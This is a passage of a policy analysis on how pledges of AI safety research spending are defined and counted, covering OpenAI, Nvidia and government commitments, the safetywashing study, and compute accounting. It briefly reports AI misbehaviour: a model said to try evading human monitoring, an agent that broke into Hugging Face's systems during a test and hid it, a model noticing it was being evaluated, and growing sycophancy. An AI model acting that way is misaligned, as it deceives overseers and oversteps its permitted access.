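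The offer may prevent harm, but it is not a pledge to fund research. OpenAI expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more common within months, and a small water utility cannot hire the security staff that a large bank can. But a utility that uses a tool to find a flaw in its control system becomes safer without anyone learning how to make AI models safer. Bengio and colleagues include cyberdefence in their list of safety topics, though even under that list a research project would qualify more easily than a utility's software licence.

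OpenAI announced the programme on the same day as its new model, Astra, which the company said could at times try to evade human monitoring. The $1 billion does not pay for research on preventing such evasion. In July, during a test, one of the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. Readers who saw the two announcements together, under a headline about "AI safety scrutiny", could easily have concluded that OpenAI was spending $1 billion to prevent such incidents.

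It is also hard to tell from the sum what the company gives up. Suppose a utility would normally pay $100,000 a year for the tools and OpenAI charges it $30,000. OpenAI could report its subsidy as the full $100,000 price or the $70,000 discount. If serving the utility costs OpenAI $20,000, the company still earns $10,000 from a customer it might not otherwise have had. These prices are invented, but the same problem arises with any subsidy that a company provides in its own products.

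The $1 billion in discounts applies only to what OpenAI sells, so part of the benefit returns to the donor, as with tied aid. The People-First AI Fund avoided this because its grantees may use any AI tool, or none.

If someone later counted this $1 billion programme as AI safety spending, it would be larger than almost everything else in the total. It is more than seven times the $130 million that the foundation announced in June for all of AI resilience. OpenAI has not presented the programme as safety research, so the company would not be to blame for that total, but a vaguely defined pledge would still allow someone to count the full amount.

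### Nvidia's compute for British universities

Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced on 14 October 2026 that it would provide $250 million of computing over five years, an average of $50 million a year, for research in Britain on the safety and security of advanced AI. University groups will use the computing to study the safety of AI agents, the security of openly available models, and defences against threats in real settings. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) names two of the groups, BOLD, led by Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London, and says Imperial College is also taking part.

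This promise is more specific than OpenAI's 20 per cent. It has a total, a period, named recipients and a list of research subjects that are recognisably AI safety. The recipients are also outside the company. Researchers at Oxford will notice if the computing does not arrive, and they are freer to complain than employees whose shares are at stake.

The weak point is the value of the computing, because Nvidia will provide capacity rather than grants. The universities cannot tell from a dollar figure how many chips they can use or for how long, since that depends on the price Nvidia puts on an hour of computing. *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also gives the sum in dollars in its headline but as £250 million in the page's description, which would be considerably more.

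It is also uncertain who will bear the cost. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but Nvidia had not settled which companies or on what terms when it made the announcement. Nvidia could announce the same $250 million in any of three cases. If it pays the cloud companies their usual price, the contribution is Nvidia's. If they give a discount, part of the contribution is theirs, and they may want to report it too. If they buy more Nvidia chips to meet the demand, some of the money returns to Nvidia as sales.

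EconoTimes reports the research pledge alongside Nvidia's plan to invest in five British start-ups. The start-ups work on AI models of biological molecules, error correction for quantum computers, a tool to optimise algorithms, neurodegenerative disease, and forecasting risks to infrastructure. Except perhaps for the forecasting company, these are general AI and technology investments, and Nvidia presumably hopes to profit from them. They should not be counted in any figure for safety research.

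The baseline is also unclear. If the universities already received free or cheap computing from Nvidia, only the increase is new. The first year's accounts could settle this if they listed the hours of computing each group received that year and the year before.

### What governments have committed

Government commitments are smaller but often easier to trace, because public bodies publish budgets. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study and test AI, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, which is AI-generated images, sound and text that people may take for real. South Korea promised $7.2 million of this over four years, or $1.8 million a year. The subject is narrow enough for an outsider to tell whether a project belongs to it. The total is less useful as a measure of yearly spending, because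 most of it is South Korea's four-year commitment.

Britain has gone furthest. In 2023 it gave an initial £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute, and the institute later reported funding of £66 million a year. That covers the whole organisation, including staff and tests of companies' models, so not all of it is research funding. Some of the testing is research by any definition, but some is closer to inspection.

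The institute's Alignment Project is nearer to a research pledge. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control, and its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Only part of the money comes from the British government. The first supporters included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which contributed computing credits as part of its support, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. Each contributor can fairly report its own part. But if Britain reported the whole £27 million and OpenAI also reported its £5.6 million, the two figures would overlap, as they do when a climate donor and a development bank both report the same loan.

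In the 2024 budget, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The $10 million was a ceiling, so the institute could have received much less without anyone breaking a promise.

South Korea and Britain have committed set sums to particular kinds of safety research. None of these government commitments is defined as a share of public spending on AI, so a government can keep its promise in full while safety research becomes a smaller part of that spending.

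## Where AI safety research ends and general AI work begins

OpenAI's security tools for water utilities, South Korea's research on synthetic content and the Superalignment team's work can all be called AI safety. Anyone adding up spending on AI safety research has to decide which of these to count, and the organisations that track the field set different boundaries for it.

### Definitions from narrow to broad

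A narrow definition covers only research to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare. They limit the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They drop bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, but still include unreliable answers and job losses. Even a list of risks doesn't show which research counts as safety research, since studying job losses, for example, does not make any AI system safer.

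*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an international agreement on a list of AI safety research projects, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. (Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also led the proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety.) It covers technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful": assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them after release and, as a separate area since this year, helping society to withstand failures and misuse. It leaves out policy research and single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars. The word "merely" means that work can qualify if it makes a model both more trustworthy and more powerful.

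The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on research plans from Britain's AI Security Institute, the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The three companies employ many of the researchers, so it would be odd to leave them out, but they would benefit from a broad definition of safety research if someone later used the list of priorities to measure their spending.

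The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University needed a definition of AI safety research that it could apply to millions of papers. It counts research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes work on bias, explainability and the safety of self-driving cars, but excludes most work on privacy and any paper about making AI more accurate or efficient in general. Safety must also be the paper's main subject, so an ordinary AI paper that ends with a short impact assessment does not count. By contrast, a project can receive the "significant" Rio marker for a secondary aim.

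The broadest term in common use is "responsible AI". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes under it safety, security and fairness, but also privacy, data quality, legal liability and environmental sustainability. A company that measures its data centres' water use is practising responsible AI in this sense, although doing so does not make its models any safer.

ETO's definition is broader than the Singapore group's on self-driving cars but narrower on cyberdefence. A pledge to fund "AI safety, broadly defined" would therefore leave unclear which of these areas it covered.

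The choice is also political. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe AI safety and AI ethics as two research communities that compete for funding and attention. They compared 3,550 papers and found that the ethics papers deal mostly with injustice and harms that have already happened, while the safety papers focus on risks that more capable systems might pose. Both communities also work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. If a company pledged $100 million for AI safety and spent it all on reducing bias, some safety researchers would accuse it of relabeling, while some ethics researchers would say it had funded the right work.

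ETO's definition is probably the easiest for an outsider to apply. It comes with lists of what to include and exclude, and analysts at ETO's parent centre refined it over several rounds of labelling papers. ETO still calls its counts estimates, because informed people disagree about borderline papers.

### Testing, compliance and security

Work can concern AI safety without being research. When a company asks a new model a standard set of dangerous questions to decide whether to release it, it is testing a product. If its staff invent a better test, or find out why models fail the old one, they are doing research, because other people can use what they learn. An outsider can rarely judge whether work is research unless the company publishes the result.

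Legal compliance overlaps with testing but also includes much work that is further from research, such as the documentation lawyers write about a model for a regulator. This work may well prevent harm, but the company must do it whether or not it has made a pledge.

An AI company needs ordinary cybersecurity to protect its servers and its customers' data, for much the same reasons a bank does. Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, is closer to AI safety because the weakness is in the AI system itself. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes defences against prompt injection among its priorities.

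AI can also help with dangers that exist without it, such as crime or network break-ins, but ETO excludes research of this kind. The Singapore group wants research on AI tools that favour defenders and on faster repair of software flaws, because AI has made attacks on software easier. Both positions are coherent, since ETO's covers systems that fail to work as intended, while the Singapore group's also covers systems that work properly but are used by criminals.

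### Training on human feedback

The boundary is harder to draw within technical AI research, because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. A language model first learns to predict text, so at that stage it may respond to a question by adding more questions. Developers then show people pairs of answers and record which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

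Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which lets people steer a system towards goals they cannot write down as rules. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The people who compare the model's answers may reward a refusal to help with a crime, but they also reward working code and clear summaries. The training thus made the model less likely to cause harm and turned it into a product people would pay for.

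*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments over whether aligning models with human preferences counts as safety research. Defenders point out that a powerful system could do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted. They say alignment makes a system easier to direct without making it more capable. Critics reply that people prefer smarter answers, so training a model to please them trains it to be smarter. They add that most of these preferences concern business tasks such as completing code and editing copy.

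### The "safetywashing" study

Ren and colleagues thought verbal arguments like these could not settle the matter, so they measured how closely safety tests track general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting other progress, such as a capability gain, as safety progress. The forum post *Beware safety-washing* compares the practice to undeserved "green" and "humane" labels, and warns that a company has less reason to do the work if it can get the label without it.

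They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they calculated the combination of tests on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, or PC₁. It gives each model i a single score:

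Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the results. For each safety test, Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). For example, if two rankings of five models match except that two pairs of neighbours have swapped places, the correlation is 80 per cent.

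The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety test that reaches this level is hard to tell apart from one more capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. In these examples from their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
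| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

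Around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. Scores on MT-Bench, the test closest to human feedback training, also had a 79.8 per cent correlation with the compute developers used to train the model. Some of the best models without chat training outscored many chat models. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and announce the increase as progress on alignment.

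The negative figures are just as important. As models became more capable, they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The top half of the table therefore doesn't show that capability research makes AI safe.

Ren and colleagues name three ways safetywashing arises. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to grantmakers. A spending pledge would add a fourth, since a company $20 million short of its target has a reason to look for safety content in its existing projects.

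### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation across different models is weak evidence of what a particular project achieved. If a team changes one model's training and makes it more truthful without making it better at anything else, that is progress in safety, even if truthfulness and capability usually rise together. Ren and colleagues accept that some measures mislead only when people compare different models and work well for comparing techniques on the same model, but they doubt that researchers will limit them to that use. For example, they say that Google DeepMind reported one version of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that version only as a check on the main test.

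Capability and safety scores could also be correlated because they share a cause. The companies with the most money may build the most capable models and also do the most safety work. Their models would rank highest on both even if capability contributed nothing to safety.

A low correlation proves even less, because a test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation does not make a test good. They left out several areas that have no well-established tests, including transparency. Their data come from models available in 2024, and they expect the correlations to change as models and training methods change.

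The study also judges some research by test scores that the research was never meant to raise. Researchers who study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do need questions that most people cannot answer. They may use a hard science exam to test whether the supervision works. Ren and colleagues answer that many methods developed with such exams amount to ways of raising scores. That is a fair warning about some projects, but it does not justify dismissing the whole area. Their conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to safety research also goes well beyond what correlations between test scores can support.

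Newer evidence suggests safety and capability sometimes conflict. Stanford HAI cites experiments in which training for one aspect of responsible AI made others worse, including cases where gains in safety reduced accuracy. A company that accepts such a loss probably isn't doing the work for commercial reasons alone. In other cases, safety and capability improve together. The Singapore group describes progress on the reliability of AI agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard", because unreliable agents are hard to sell. Excluding all work with a commercial benefit would therefore leave out some of the most useful safety research, but counting everything with a safety benefit would cover much of what AI companies do anyway.

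### Six test cases

The following cases are difficult for different reasons, and any definition of AI safety research has to deal with all of them. The sums are invented.

1. Feedback training for a commercial model. A company spends $50 million on human feedback for its next chatbot. No invoice separates the part that makes the chatbot safer from the part that makes it more useful, and the company would have to do most of this training anyway. But the budget may also contain a study of why models learn to flatter the people who rate them, which is safety research by almost any definition.

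2. Interpretability research. This work tries to find out how a model produces its answers by examining what happens inside it. It might one day expose a model that conceals its aims, and it might also show engineers how to make a model faster or more accurate. Nobody can know which when the project starts. In the conference survey *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, interpretability is the largest branch of safety research, with 657 of 2,328 papers, so a decision to exclude it would shrink the field by more than a quarter.

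3. Pre-release testing required by law. Much of this testing is routine compliance, but old tests stop working. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model so often remarked that it was being tested that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its alignment, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Somebody then has to invent a better test, and that is research even if a law made it necessary.

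4. A misuse filter. A company builds a program that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Here the aim is clearly safety, and the filter does not make the model more capable. The difficulty is that designing the filter might cost $5 million, while running it on every message might cost $50 million a year. The running cost prevents harm but teaches nobody anything new, and it grows with the number of customers. A company could therefore report a large rise in safety spending simply because it sold more.

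5. A cyberdefence product. A company sells a tool that finds flaws in its customers' software. ETO and the Singapore group disagree about research on AI for cyberdefence, but neither was deciding whether a finished product counts as research. Attackers could also use a tool that finds flaws, so whether it reduces harm depends on who gets it first and how quickly they repair what it finds. OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised security tools is a real example.

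6. A public computing centre open to all AI researchers. A government spends $200 million on chips that university groups can use for any AI project. Some will study how to keep models under human control and others will build better image generators. When the government announces the centre, it cannot know how the groups will divide the time. Its purpose is to support AI research in general, yet for a safety researcher who cannot afford commercial prices it may be worth more than a small grant.

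### How large the field looks

The definition also changes the apparent size of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* is the narrowest of three recent counts of papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading AI conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Ethics, fairness, reliability and general explainability were in separate categories from safety. Stanford HAI searched papers from six conferences for keywords linked to responsible AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* applied its own definition to AI research published in English anywhere.

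| Count | Papers | Share of AI papers | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 744 in 2025 | 6.1% | Share up from 0.3% in 2019 |
| Stanford HAI | 1,521 in 2025 | About 8% at the four general conferences | Share flat since 2019 |
| ETO | About 45,000 in 2018–2023 | About 2% | Annual number up 312% from 2018 to 2023 |

ETO finds by far the most papers but the smallest share, because it compares them with all AI research, not just work at leading conferences. Its 2 per cent is close to the 1–3 per cent that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2023 as evidence of neglect. Newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply roughly 56,000 papers for 2019–2024, since the 11,829 with American authors made up 21 per cent of the total.

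The trends differ even more than the totals. By the narrow count, safety's share of conference papers grew about eighteenfold between 2019 and 2025, and it reached 8.3 per cent in the two conferences counted so far for 2026. By the broad count, the share of responsible AI did not grow. Researchers may have moved from older topics such as fairness to the risks of the most capable models, and they may also have begun to describe similar work as safety research. Most of the growth came from people outside the specialised safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to such an organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked for 2026. An influx of new people could explain this, but so could the label becoming popular. Some of the gap between the two trends may also be due to method, since one count used keywords and the other used a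 language model.

Both conference counts miss a good deal of safety research because researchers publish much of it as preprints and blog posts. The narrow count includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted.

Staff estimates depend on similar choices. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The Singapore group's scope would exclude most of the 500, who work on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and they leave out people who spend only part of their time on safety. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another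 thought the total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. A company that counted everyone working on feedback training, filters and release tests would report a far higher figure.

Spending is the hardest to estimate, because the large AI companies do not publish separate accounts for safety research. If each of the 600 technical staff costs $500,000 a year, including overheads and some compute, the narrow field costs roughly $300 million a year. Adding the 500 non-technical staff at the same rate brings the total to roughly $550 million.

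A broad definition of AI safety research leads to much larger sums. In a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI cites, 41 per cent of companies with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more in responsible AI. At that rate, 41 out of 100 such companies would spend at least $1 billion in total. But the survey covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and the money pays for specialist staff, software and legal advice, so little of it is likely to be research.

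The weakest figure in the narrow estimate is the $500,000 per person. It might be generous for a doctoral student who studies small models on a university computer, but a researcher at a leading AI company could spend more than that on compute in a month by running a few large experiments.

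## Counting the money: compute, gifts in kind, baselines and shares

Even if everyone agreed on which projects are AI safety research, two honest accountants could report very different totals for them, because much of what companies and governments give is not cash. It may be time on a company's chips, a data centre shared by all kinds of researchers, or a lower tax bill.

### What counts as research spending

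Statisticians had a standard definition of research long before anyone pledged money for AI safety. OECD countries still survey research spending using a guide that came out of a 1963 meeting of national experts in Frascati, Italy. The seventh edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines research and development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or finds new uses for it. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

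These criteria exclude a lot of spending before anyone has to decide what safety is. Running a finished misuse filter, for example, is neither novel nor uncertain. But the criteria don't separate safety research from capability research, since developing a new way to make a chatbot better at selling insurance can meet all five.

The OECD counts government research funding that is provided for in the budget. It does not count research that a state-owned company pays for out of its own sales. Countries may report authorisations, obligations or outlays, as long as each sticks to one. Suppose a parliament lets an agency spend up to $50 million on safety research this year, the agency signs contracts worth $30 million, and it pays out $12 million by December. The country could legitimately report $50 million in authorisations, $30 million in obligations or $12 million in outlays, so adding one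 country's authorisations to another's outlays gives a total that means very little.

A pledge to spend a share of a budget can be hard to verify, as US spending on AI research shows. SCSP (2024), a think tank that works on technology competition, put federal spending at roughly $3 billion, compared with the $32 billion target a national commission had set three years earlier. It found no standard, timely reporting of what Congress had authorised and what it had provided, and many agencies had received less than the law allowed. If the government had pledged a tenth of its AI research budget to safety that year, the pledge would have been worth about $300 million, but nobody could have confirmed the figure.

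### What a gift of compute is worth

Imagine that a company gives universities 50 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being the use of one AI chip for one hour. With invented prices, the gift has at least four values:

| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $5.00 | $250 million |
| Market price, as a large customer would negotiate it | $3.00 | $150 million |
| Full cost to the company, including wear on the chips | $2.00 | $100 million |
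| Extra electricity, if the chips would have stood idle | $0.50 | $25 million |

Like the face value of a loan, the list price is a poor measure of what the giver gives up. It is a defensible measure of what the universities receive, since a small research group that had to buy its own computing might pay $5 an hour. But a company that reports $250 million as its own effort has overstated its cost by 150 per cent in the third row and tenfold in the last.

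It is less clear how often chips would really stand idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026 as supply tightened. Gan cites Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement, in which the company says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A company in that position could have sold the hours it gave away, so the gift costs it the market price, which is $150 million in the example. Some idle compute is also unavailable to give. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define idle compute as downtime, new racks that have not started work, and spare chips kept ready for breakdowns. A university could do little with any of these. The bottom row therefore fits a slump, or a company that bought too many chips, better than it fits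 2026.

Credits that nobody uses cost the giver almost nothing. If the universities use only 30 million of the 50 million hours, the giver's cost falls from $100 million to $60 million, while the announced value remains $250 million. Researchers may leave credits unused because their software runs on another maker's chips, or because they can't afford an engineer to set up the experiments.

A pledge in dollars, like Nvidia's to British universities, also buys more or less computing as prices change. After a 30 per cent rise, $250 million at list price buys about 38 million of the chip-hours in the example instead of 50 million. A pledge in units of computing fixes the amount delivered, but the company can spend less to fulfil it as chips improve. Epoch AI says that AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, an amount of computing that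 costs $20 million in the first year costs about $7 million in the fifth, so a company that delivers four years late saves most of the money.

Free access to a company's own AI model is even harder to value, because nobody else sells quite the same thing and there may be no market price to compare it with. Staff time is easier to value. If a company lends an engineer to a safety institute for a year, the cost is the engineer's salary and overheads, not the fee a consultant would charge.

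### Data centres, equity stakes and tax relief

Most of the money for a data centre is spent before it opens, and the centre then runs for years. A government can count the full cost of the building and chips when it pays for them, or it can spread that cost over their working life. Either method is sound on its own. But if the government reports $400 million for construction and then $80 million a year for computing time, it will have counted the same cost twice within five years.

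The larger question is how much of a shared computing centre to attribute to safety research. The operator's logs can show this afterwards if someone classifies the projects, and the share may change every year.

An investor who buys equity still owns something after paying. Suppose a government buys $50 million of shares in a start-up that sells tools for testing AI models. If the shares are worth $50 million, the government has given nothing away, as with a loan on market terms. If they are worth $35 million, it has given away $15 million. The amount given away doesn't show how much research the money funds, because the start-up may spend most of it on sales.

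Tax relief creates a risk that two contributors will claim the same research. If a company spends $100 million on safety research and the government lowers its tax bill by $20 million for doing so, the company has borne $80 million of the cost and the government $20 million. If the company reports $100 million and the government reports $20 million, the total is $120 million for $100 million of research. Ordinary research tax relief also covers work on more capable models, so a government would need companies' records of their safety spending to know how much of the relief to count as safety funding.

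Governments and companies also often quote several years of funding as one number. A pledge of $500 million over five years sounds ten times as large as an open-ended pledge of $50 million a year, but after ten years both will have cost $500 million. The total also doesn't show when the money will arrive, which can matter as much as the amount.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the timing of safety work could matter. It follows one company over 18 months, during which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best experts. It starts from an assumed 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI in that time. If the company raises safety's share of compute from 5 to a constant 14.8 per cent, which leaves customers worse off, the chance falls to 57.7 per cent. A schedule that burdens customers equally, but starts with more than a third of compute in safety and then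 tapers off, lowers it to 51 per cent. Early knowledge helps more because more of the danger is still ahead. These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts, and the case for spending early weakens if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. Still, a five-year total would not show whether most of the money came in the first year or the last.

### A pledge of $1,000 million

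Suppose a government announces $1,000 million for safe AI over five years. The pledge has five parts, listed below in millions of dollars.

| Part of the pledge | Announced | Counts as new safety research | Government's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing centre, 10% used for safety | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Compute donated by a company, at list price | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Existing budget of the national safety institute | 150 | 0 | 0 |
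| "Trustworthy AI" grants, half of which qualify | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| New grants for safety research | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 190 |

The donated compute counts for $100 million because it costs the company 40 per cent of list price. It is the company's contribution, so the government should leave it out of any figure for its own effort. That leaves $38 million a year from the government, compared with the $200 million the headline implies.

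The statements in the announcement could all be true. The centre will exist, the company will provide the chips and the institute will keep testing models. A defender of the government could also dispute several of the entries.

The institute's $150 million is the hardest item to leave out, since all of it may pay for excellent safety research. It counts as zero here because the table measures only what the pledge adds. A total of the country's support for safety research should include it, and would come to $440 million. If the institute's funding had been about to run out, renewing it would count as new money under any sensible test of additionality, even though the institute already existed.

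The compute could count for more or less than $100 million. If the company turned away customers who would have paid $150 million, the total rises to $340 million. If researchers use only 60 per cent of the hours, which cost $60 million, the total falls to $250 million.

The centre is the biggest item and the least certain, because safety researchers' 10 per cent share of its time is a guess until it has run for a while. If their share turns out to be 30 per cent, the centre counts for $120 million and the total becomes $370 million. If we keep that generous figure for the centre, and count the compute at market price and the institute's budget in full, the total is $570 million. The remaining $430 million would still consist of the centre's spending on image generators, medical AI and whatever else it runs, grants that do not qualify, and the difference between list price and market price.

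### One third of what?

A share looks harder to inflate than a sum, because it puts a company's safety research next to its other research. But a share has two parts, and the company draws up both:

Safety share = spending on safety research ÷ spending on all AI research

Take a company that spends $90 million of its $900 million research budget on safety, or 10 per cent. It promises to reach the one third that Bengio and colleagues propose. It could do so in any of these ways (figures in millions of dollars):

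| What the company does | Safety research | Research budget | Extra safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds new money for safety | 405 | 1,215 | 315 |
| Moves staff and chips from capability research | 300 | 900 | 210 |
| Reclassifies 210 of existing work as safety | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| Moves 630 out of the research budget | 90 | 270 | 0 |

New money has to total $315 million, not $210 million, because it increases the total budget as well as safety spending. Reclassifying takes no new money. A company could combine the last two methods to make each change less conspicuous. If it relabels $110 million as safety research and moves $300 million into "product development", it reports $200 million of safety research out of $600 million, exactly a third.

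The Frascati criteria limit this a little. Much of the training of a new model would probably remain in the budget as experimental development, but answering customers' questions would not. Coding assistants used by a company's own engineers, fine-tuning for a large client, and free versions of a chatbot whose conversations help train the next one are borderline cases.

Published figures suggest how far safety's share of research compute can rise while its share of all compute stays the same. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60 per cent in 2025. If a company had followed OpenAI's path while giving safety research a steady 5 per cent of all its compute, safety's share of research compute would have risen from 6.7 to 10 per cent, only because more of the company's compute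 went to serving customers.

According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement shows that paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 per cent in the first period and 73 per cent in the second, went to other uses, including research, internal use and people who use its models for free. If a company counted all of that as research one year and excluded free users the next, it would be correcting an error, since serving them is not research, but it would also appear to have raised safety's share of research compute. For example, if free users made up a third (an invented figure) of the 73 per cent, excluding them would raise a safety share of 6 per cent to 9 per cent.

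That 6 per cent is close to the best published number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for 13–20 July. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. If R&D took 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute at the time, safety research used 3.6 per cent of the total, whereas a third of R&D compute would be 20 per cent. One week is too short to establish a baseline, because a single large experiment could change the figure substantially.

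*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is fair for total compute, which leaves traces in chip orders, electricity use and cloud bills, but much less true of how it is divided among uses. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement as saying that the company assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the accounts needed for a pledge of a share of compute may not exist yet.

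Even with complete accounts, the share of compute a company devotes to safety would depend on what counts as safety work and which total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company might publish: 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for research with little effect on capabilities, 4 per cent for programs that watch for misuse, and the rest serving customers or idle. If only the research with little effect on capabilities counts as safety work, the company devotes 4 per cent of all its compute to safety, or 6 per cent of its research compute. If the company adds the misuse programs to both the safety work and the research total, safety's share of research compute rises to 11 per cent.

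### The edges of a company and the growth of its budget

It can be unclear which compute counts as a company's own. Microsoft and other cloud providers run OpenAI's models for their customers, and OpenAI earns revenue from this but does not control the chips. Epoch AI estimates that including these chips would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most. A promise of a fifth of "our compute" would grow by the same proportion.

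The uncertainty is greater in large technology groups. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. If so, a pledge of a given percentage of compute would provide less than half as much if it came from DeepMind rather than Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that DeepMind's research is not cleanly separated from Google's ordinary business.

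Budgets measured in money raise the same problem. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and estimates the company's total expenses that year at about $9.7 billion. A third of the training costs would be about $1.4 billion, while a third of total expenses would be about $3.2 billion. The research budget probably lies between training costs and total expenses because it includes researchers' salaries, which Epoch AI could not separate from other costs.

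Safety's share of research compute also doesn't show whether the company took compute from customers or from capability research to reach it. In Gan's starting case, capability research gets 50 per cent of all compute, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent, so safety has 9 per cent of research compute. Raising safety to 14.8 per cent of all compute at the customers' expense lifts its share of research compute to 23 per cent without slowing capability research. Taking the compute from capability research instead lifts the share to 27 per cent and delays stronger models. In Gan's model, whether that delay is worthwhile depends on several assumptions, including how much customers would gain from getting better models and more compute sooner. If capability research already has more than 64 per cent of all compute, Gan finds that the company should take some of it for safety before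 taking any from customers. Anthropic's figure of 73 per cent suggests that this applies to Anthropic, though the figure includes free users and internal work.

Nor does doubling the share double what the company learns. Gan assumes that the speed of safety learning, compared with its speed at a 5 per cent share, is

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half stands for what a company learns anyway, for example by watching how its released models behave. The square root means each further chip adds less than the one before. Under this formula, going from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only 21 per cent. Nobody has measured the true relationship, but few research managers would expect doubling the chips to double the results.

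The strongest argument for pledging a share of spending is that AI companies grow so fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A pledge of $100 million a year would have equalled 23 per cent of that spending in 2023, but only about 0.25 per cent at the 2026 rate of close to $40 billion a year.

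## Rules that would keep general AI investment out

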